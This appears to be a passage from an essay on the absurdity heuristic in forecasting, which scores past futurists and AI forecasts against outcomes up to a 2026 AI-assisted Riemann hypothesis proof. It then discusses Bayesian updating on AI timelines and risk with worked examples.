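Someone who gave each forecast a 50% chance would have scored −0.69. Kahn and Wiener did worse than this because they were too confident that the forecasts would come true, whereas Yudkowsky accused people who cry "Absurd!" of doing worse than "I don't know". Muehlhauser considers a milder interpretation, in which Kahn and Wiener gave each forecast a 65–90% chance, but even at 65% they would have scored −0.77. The estimate that 45% of the forecasts came true is also uncertain, because many were vague and the experts often disagreed about which had come true.

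Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities", including antigravity, interstellar travel and substantial colonies on the Moon or planets. They said they did not believe that any would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever". This is a rare list of forecasts that experts rejected in advance, and none of the ten had come true by 2000, but ten cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if 15% of such forecasts came true, a list of ten would contain no successes about 20% of the time. Above roughly that 15% rate, giving each forecast a 1% chance scores worse than giving it a 50% chance.

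### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted forecasters who were not famous for being right, so he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of that non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

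Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages. The middle column below shows what happens if they count as misses:

| Writer | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, counting ambiguous as misses | Correct among difficult predictions (rated 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
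| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 37% | 25 of 62 (40%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov but thought Heinlein's record was really bad.

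Critics doubted both the sample and the scoring. Science fiction writers whose ideas aged badly may be less likely to remain famous, so choosing the Big Three may have favoured good forecasters after all. Some predictions scored as correct were only claims that something might happen, or that an existing trend would continue. Arb initially scored as correct Heinlein's claim that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, but changed the score to ambiguous after a reader objected.

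Stricter grading of other futurists gives much lower figures. If a prediction must come true as written to count, Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right on a list that a business partner cited as proof of 86% accuracy. His few successes were mostly unremarkable, such as predicting that the economy would not collapse. His bolder claims did badly, including one from 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scores about 3% for the first part of a 1997 book, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon about 10% for a 1998 book.

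Karnofsky judged Kurzweil less harshly. He cites a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. But these totals combine votes from volunteers who each rated different predictions. Averaging the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019 puts only three closest to "true", 32 closest to "false", and the rest in between.

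A hit rate of 44% or 7% therefore depends heavily on how bold the predictions were and how generously someone graded them. Muehlhauser found long-range forecasts hard to learn from, partly because they are often too vague to judge. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so one can't check their calibration. Karnofsky argued that forecasts of transformative AI deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. But Asimov's successes include phone screens and unmanned Mars landings, and his hit rate on such predictions may not carry over to a forecast as sweeping as transformative AI.

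### Difficulty as a stand-in for absurdity

None of these projects asked people at the time how absurd each forecast sounded. Arb's difficulty ratings come closest, because they estimate how far a prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Of the 171 correct predictions, 25 (14.6%) were rated difficult, compared with 37 of the 218 incorrect ones (17.0%). Dividing these percentages gives a rough likelihood ratio of 0.86, so a rating of difficult would lower a credence of 20% only to about 18%.

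The ratio varies greatly between writers. For Heinlein it is about 0.13, which would cut the same 20% to about 3%. For Asimov and Clarke together it is 1.3, so their difficult predictions did slightly better than their other predictions. These figures are imprecise because there are so few difficult predictions, but they suggest that how much to doubt a strange forecast depends on who makes it.

These scores probably understate how much strangeness counts against a prediction. All three writers published only the odd ideas they found credible, so the sample leaves out many they would have dismissed as absurd. The scorers also knew how each prediction had turned out, and "prescient" is a natural word for one that came true. Hindsight can also work the other way. Leech recalled often smirking at a prediction before realising it had come true under a different name.

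## How absurd-sounding forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The field's founders expected machines to match people within a generation and were decades too early. Since 2022, people with excellent forecasting records have given low probabilities to feats that AI systems achieved within a few years. Whether someone finds bold or cautious forecasts absurd may therefore depend on whether they remember only the early failures or have followed only the last few years.

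### Any work that a man can do

Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the original sources of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. The forecast failed badly on either date. Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

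Other pioneers were just as hopeful. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine that could set off explosive scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Forecasters who hedged were less wrong than those who didn't. In 1965, Good wrote that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. If he meant 60%, his log score is ln 0.4, or −0.92, only slightly worse than the −0.69 for a 50% forecast. If Minsky meant 95% by "convinced", his score is −3.0.

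Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate how strong it was. The boldest quotation of the period is from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the Moon for months. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. So even near the height of the hype, most of these scientists did not share Simon's forecast.

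Simon's own forecast was also less sweeping than it sounds. He made separate claims about what machines would be able to do and who would have a job. He expected people to keep working wherever machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as in operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. His advice about training was much further off than his forecast about images, because software has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

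### The Dartmouth plan and its critic

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the failed early forecasts about AI looked sensible at the time. In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months trying to get machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The scientists expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. An impartial reader would have had good reason to trust them, because they included the founder of information theory and the designer of an early IBM computer, and they had broken the work down carefully.

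In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected it to continue. He also thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. For several decades he was largely right. Muehlhauser guesses, though not confidently, that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

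Dreyfus went too far when he concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that researchers would eventually have to look beyond digital computers. The AI systems that now prove theorems run on digital computers. Still, the scientists who found him absurd in 1965 had a plan that failed.

Armstrong and his co-authors attribute the scientists' mistake to judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. Computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people could manage, so understanding English, which any child can do, seemed within reach. In fact, tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, a pattern researchers later named Moravec's paradox.

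Later forecasters did not do much better. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed with one another as widely as non-experts did. These predictions were all published, so they probably over-represent people with bold views. They are also not fully independent. About 70% of the forecasts in a collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

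After about 1973, according to Muehlhauser, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The lesson from those failures was right for 1973 but could mislead people once the methods had changed.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

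In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172.

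One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It happened in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score without external tools, as Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes. The superforecasters had given this 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The table below gives the probability and log score for each result:

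| Outcome | Superforecasters | Log score | Domain experts | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | −3.77 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | −2.38 | 21.4% | −1.54 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | −2.63 | 25% | −1.39 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | −1.60 | 43.5% | −0.83 |
| Average | 9.7% | −2.60 | 24.6% | −1.55 |

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad, and the experts gave 8.6%. When an AI did win, the superforecasters' log score on that question was 1.32 lower than the experts'. If no AI had won, it would have been only 0.07 higher. The superforecasters would therefore need about twenty similar questions on which the unlikely event didn't happen to make up for one on which it did. Their forecast was still much better than confidently dismissing the possibility as absurd. A forecast of one in a thousand would have scored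 −6.91, compared with −3.77 for the superforecasters.

The four results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. A forecaster who missed that improvement would probably have done badly on every question. Treating the results as independent therefore gives a likelihood ratio that is far too high, about 65 in favour of the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'.

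The institute later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks leading AI researchers, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists for forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts were still off by about five years, but on a test that small, solving two or three more problems can raise the score a lot.

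### Hydrogen, carbon capture and "no change"

The participants in the 2022 tournament did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be taking far more carbon dioxide out of the air:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
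| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better scores on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

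Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

"No change" is close to the absurdity heuristic, since it treats any departure from the present as improbable. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster using it would have predicted that no AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The rule can therefore score well on average while missing the changes that matter most to a forecaster of AI. Extending the trend fits the evidence on AI better, but it requires a series of past results, and nobody has one for events such as human extinction.

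The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the people with the best short-range scores held distinctive views on extinction and other long-range risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a forecaster's short-range record, including the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad, is little reason to trust or distrust their estimate of extinction risk. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

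### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 it had recognised only one solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of these problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert among 277 gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. The experts differed widely, though. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave no more than 10%.

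On November 20, 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is one of the seven problems. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

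Some forecasters had expected a much longer wait. In about November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" to isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* But 21 forecasters on the same site predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059. If we treat that as an even chance by then, and assume the same chance in every year, it implies only about a 2% chance of a solution in the first year. In an earlier survey, whose results are listed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI experts had predicted that machines would be able to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066.

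In 2014, Armstrong and his co-authors had used this problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of one whose solution date nobody could predict. They distinguished goals that people can reach by steady work, which forecasters can often predict, from goals that need a new insight. They thought that if human-level AI needed insights of that kind, forecasts of its date would be much less reliable. Nobody predicted the date of the proof with any precision, which supports their view. Their argument is a reason to spread probability over many years, including the next few.

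### Checking 17 million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and the source code of a proof instead of a conventional paper. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code was 17 million lines long, far too many for anyone to read closely.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day and described four checks. First, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Second, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same result. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem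 would not prove the hypothesis. Fourth, several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

Rubinstein (2026) reports further checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the proof's main theorems rely on. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

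Nobody has yet finished an explanation that mathematicians can read in the usual way. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages and still relies on the Lean code for the hardest parts. The checks establish that the theorem is true, so most mathematical questions would not have to wait for a readable explanation, but the lack of one affects how the panel's forecasts will score.

### When a correct forecast can still lose

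LEAP settles its question by the Clay Institute's rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes them in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. For AI to count as having substantially assisted, five experts on the problem would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI.

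A solution released in November 2026 can't complete a two-year wait by the end of 2027. The panel's answer for 2027 should therefore be "no", even though AI helped to solve the problem with more than a year to spare. The same forecast looks good or bad depending on which event one scores:

| Forecast for 2027 | Log score under the prize rules ("no") | Log score for a correct proof by then ("yes") |
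|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Mayland, 2% | −0.02 | −3.91 |

Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and cut his forecast almost to zero because of it. He deserves the better score he gets under the rules, because he read the question more carefully. He still thought the mathematics was within reach, and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians.

The result for 2030 is still open. A paper would have to appear by the end of 2028 for the two years to pass in time. With the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award, and a similar delay now would run past 2030. In late November 2026, the proof had neither a full written account nor the institute's recognition, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

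### Why the low forecasts were low

LEAP asked its panelists to explain their answers. Like Mayland, many who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, which has nothing to do with how strange the idea sounded.

Others used a base rate. Only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, which implies about an 18% chance of another solution within five years. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, on average about a century ago. At a rate of one solution in seven problems per hundred years, there is only about a 4% chance of solving any of the remaining six within five years. Both figures include solutions found without AI, so the median expert's 20% for 2030 was higher than the historical record alone would justify. The experts were making some allowance for AI's progress, but not enough.

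Some panelists doubted AI's abilities. They wrote that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", that the Olympiad was for gifted teenagers using known techniques, or that AI would first need a different architecture. One expert thought that current systems couldn't do this kind of creative work. That may have been a fair description of the systems of 2025, but the forecast was about what their successors could do by 2030 or 2040. The panelists were judging what was possible by looking for precedents, as adults seem to do in other areas. The optimists did the same, citing the Olympiad gold and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

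This is evidence of a mistake related to the absurdity heuristic, but it doesn't show that the heuristic caused the low forecasts. People can be unaware of how they formed an impression, and may find respectable reasons for it afterwards. To test whether it did, the organisers would have had to ask forecasters how absurd each outcome sounded before asking for a probability, and then check whether the ratings predicted the errors.

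Mayland found the prize problems extremely hard, but he tried to correct for that intuition by reminding himself of Moravec's paradox, which meant they might be easier for a machine than they seemed to him. The scientists at Dartmouth had made the opposite error, expecting language to be easy for computers because it was easy for people. Judging a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for people made forecasters too hopeful in 1955 and made some too cautious seventy years later. A forecaster who finds an AI achievement absurd because only a genius could manage it therefore has little reason to trust that impression.

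### From test scores to the wider world

The forecasts so far were mostly about what AI systems can do. A larger survey also covered some of the effects on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, grades the forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025. It does not grade the dated events in *AI 2027*, but it tests a similar outlook, in which AI takes over AI research and progress then surges. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts did well on tests of AI and less well elsewhere:

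| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
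| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People whose long-range views many would call absurd thus made good forecasts of most test scores a year ahead. This only weakly supports those views, because participants who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, and if anything slightly better. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy likewise differed little between participants with different views about extinction.

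Cybench was the only test on which the forecasts were far off. Some participants who explained their forecasts wrote that the problems were very hard, without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public. Only the first reason resembles the absurdity heuristic.

Among the social results, participants greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They underestimated revenue even though most of them already expected AI to transform the world. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But the companies' combined revenue rate also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and many participants had assumed that earlier growth of two or three times would continue. Anyone who inferred from the surprising test scores that everything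 else would also move faster than expected would have been right about revenue but wrong about public opinion.

How soon an ability has an effect probably depends on who has to act first. A company can start paying for a better model the day it comes out, but a new drug has to pass clinical trials and regulators first. LEAP's median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to make up only 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027. Some panelists noted that approval usually takes more than ten years. Several of the more optimistic panelists thought AI would shorten the wait, through faster design and perhaps simulations that replace part of a trial.

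Mayland made a similar distinction when he forecast driverless taxis. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He thought the taxis would spread slowly because each city has its own rules and companies have to build the cars. He expected them to provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. The same superforecaster gave AI twice the probability that the panel did of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. He saw no contradiction between the two forecasts.

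## Setting probabilities for AI timelines and outcomes

A forecaster can follow an argument about AI, find nothing wrong with it, and still not believe the conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was in this position for years. When someone told him about the risk from AI at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later came to think the case for concern was strong, but it didn't feel real to him. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to think it would all become computer clusters. He once asked someone at the research institute where he worked how to imagine an AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives".

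### What a gut feeling is worth

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, Carlsmith explains why he came to trust this gut disbelief less. He first treated it as an important signal, because a gut feeling can be wiser than an explicit argument. But gut feelings respond poorly to anything abstract. Recruits who leave for war among flags and cheering relatives may agree that some of their friends will die, but not expect it at a gut level until they reach the front. Most people also don't feel that they are going to die, which is hardly evidence that they won't.

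He also noticed his feelings changing when he had learned almost nothing new. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that he was very likely to see a result like this. He had also expected language models to improve quickly, but the latest ones still startled him. If an event that someone fully expected changes how they feel about a forecast, their earlier feeling did not fully reflect what they already knew.

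Carlsmith still thinks a gut feeling deserves attention, and that someone who claims to believe a forecast but neither feels nor acts as if it were true should ask why. He also warns that people who urge others to ignore their gut feelings are sometimes trying, deliberately or not, to get past a useful defence.

### Arguments one can't refute

That defence matters most against someone who argues better than the listener. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing a conclusion once they have heard a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but later realised that forming beliefs this way would be a terrible idea. Someone with his education could win arguments against many people whether or not he was right, so they would be unwise to change their minds every time they lost.

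He found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that if false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones, being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true, and he should keep his prior belief.

Suppose a skilled advocate can produce an argument that a listener can't fault for 90% of true conclusions and 85% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so hearing such an argument should raise her credence in its conclusion from 20% to only 21%. If she knows the subject well enough to find the flaw in most bad arguments, so that only 30% of false conclusions get past her, hearing an argument she can't fault should raise her credence from 20% to 43%.

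Alexander was glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because they are the ones who discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A forecaster can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the advocate's skill. If an argument about AI implies that test scores will rise at a certain rate, she can wait a year and check.

### What today's credence implies about tomorrow's

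Carlsmith's main tool is a rule about future beliefs. If E is something a forecaster may learn and H is the forecast, then

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

A forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If that average is higher than her present credence, she should raise her credence now.

The rule limits how often she can expect to become much more worried. Suppose she gives a catastrophe from AI a 2% chance. Imagine that she will write down her credence on the day it first reaches 20%, or its final value if it never does. The average of what she might write down must still be 2%. If m is her chance of ever reaching 20%, those cases contribute at least m × 20% to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So

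m × 20% ≤ 2%, and therefore m ≤ 10%

A credence has at most a 1/k chance of ever growing k-fold. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad's earlier estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and he doubts that anyone can sensibly estimate such risks.

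Carlsmith broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Since the catastrophe he had in mind required such systems, his estimates implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once they existed. He then tried to imagine facing billions of machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. If he would have put the risk at 20% in that situation, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

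Such a person could also lose money. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks a future model has an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. She agrees that if the model turns out to be that capable, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. By her present lights the ticket would then be worth $20. But when the model arrives she jumps to 50%, and has to sell for $30 something she now values at $50. (Collecting the winnings might be difficult.)

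A forecaster should adopt now the probability she expects to hold later only if she trusts her future judgement. Someone who is afraid of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to think so now. Carlsmith trusts his future judgement about AI because he will have seen more by then.

### Changes that one can see coming

A forecaster may still know which way her credence will probably move. If she is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper, her credence will almost certainly rise to 100%. The small chance that it will fall to zero offsets this, so her expected change is zero. Evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time.

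In some cases, however, a forecaster can reasonably expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is drifting down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers will therefore probably pass no sign, see their risk rise to 10%, and then probably survive. A passenger whose estimate jumped to 50% when no sign appeared would not have believed her original figures. Similarly, someone who expects very capable AI but thinks it will probably turn out safe can expect to grow only a little more worried.

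*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that named forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 nearly all who changed their forecasts moved them later, and from January to April 2026 everyone who changed a forecast moved it earlier again. Bayesians can sometimes predict the direction of their next change, contrary to what the piece says, as long as the changes they expect average out to zero.

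A credence that goes back and forth too often is also suspicious. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a credence of 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips should therefore be less than half a per cent.

The largest recent change in timelines followed a report in November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up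 that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance that before 2029 there would be a superhuman AI researcher, which they define roughly as a system that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. After the report, they all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027.

A large change of mind was legitimate if the report surprised them enough. If E is the evidence, P(H | E) can't exceed P(H) / P(E), so evidence with a 4% chance of turning up can raise a credence up to 25-fold. Mowshowitz thinks many people were instead making up for a failure to update earlier, since AI companies had been describing much the same pace. He asks what they had expected METR to find. Someone who gave such a report a 50% chance could at most double any credence after reading it.

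A forecaster who finds that an old estimate was simply wrong should still correct it at once, even if the correction makes her earlier self look like a bad Bayesian. Carlsmith imagines a dialogue in which someone demands the probability that a potato will be the next president, is told "One in 10^50", and objects when the answer changes to one in 10^40, although the first number was never a considered forecast.

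### One forecast worked through

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2050, with people still in control of AI. Her figures below are invented.

She starts by listing mutually exclusive outcomes. AI systems may take control away from people. If they don't, economic growth may become explosive. If neither happens, AI may still learn to do virtually all expert mental work while growth stays at ordinary rates, or technical progress may stall before that. She adds "none of these" for anything else, such as a war or a treaty that stops AI development.

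Then she compares how absurd the outcomes seem. They all seem at least somewhat strange when she pictures them in 2050, and the strangeness they share cancels out, as it did for theories of the mind. "None of these" seems ordinary only because it is vague, so she imagines a few versions of it and finds them about as odd as a stall. This leaves the extra strangeness of explosive growth and of machines in control.

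She now looks for the source of that difference. Machines in control seem strange because machines have always been tools, but her prior already includes that base rate. She knows of no physical limit that would prevent an economy from doubling in under three years. No economy has ever grown that fast, but her prior includes this too, so she doesn't count it again. She has left out one economic bottleneck, which is that power stations and chip factories take years to build. She judges such long delays to be two thirds as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. She applies that ratio once, in place of the feeling of absurdity.

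Once a forecaster names a reason, other people can check it. For example, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from about 2018 to 2021 that AI progress would soon stall. The computing power used in training was supposedly doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. The inference was reasonable, but the doubling time was probably closer to six to ten months.

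Next she allows for a broken argument. Her main reason to expect explosive growth is the argument that AI systems could replace workers and researchers, and she gives it a 50% chance of being sound:

| Outcome by 2050 | If the argument is sound | If it is flawed | Average | After counting the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth, people in control | 44% | 4% | 24% | 17% |
| AI systems take control | 10% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
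| AI does expert work, ordinary growth | 18% | 50% | 34% | 37% |
| Technical progress stalls | 18% | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| None of these | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

To get the last column, she multiplies 24% by two thirds and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If she had treated explosive growth like an absurd everyday claim and used the ratio of 1/19, her probability would have been below 2%.

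She checks the 17% by imagining herself in 2032. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will have taken over AI research by then, and that in that case she would raise her probability of explosive growth to 50%. But 40% of 50% is 20%, which is more than 17%, so her numbers are inconsistent. The rule doesn't determine which of them she should change. On reflection, she thinks that factories would still take years to build and that she would raise her probability only to 35%. If AI had not taken over research, she would lower it to 5%. The average is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 5%, which is 17%.

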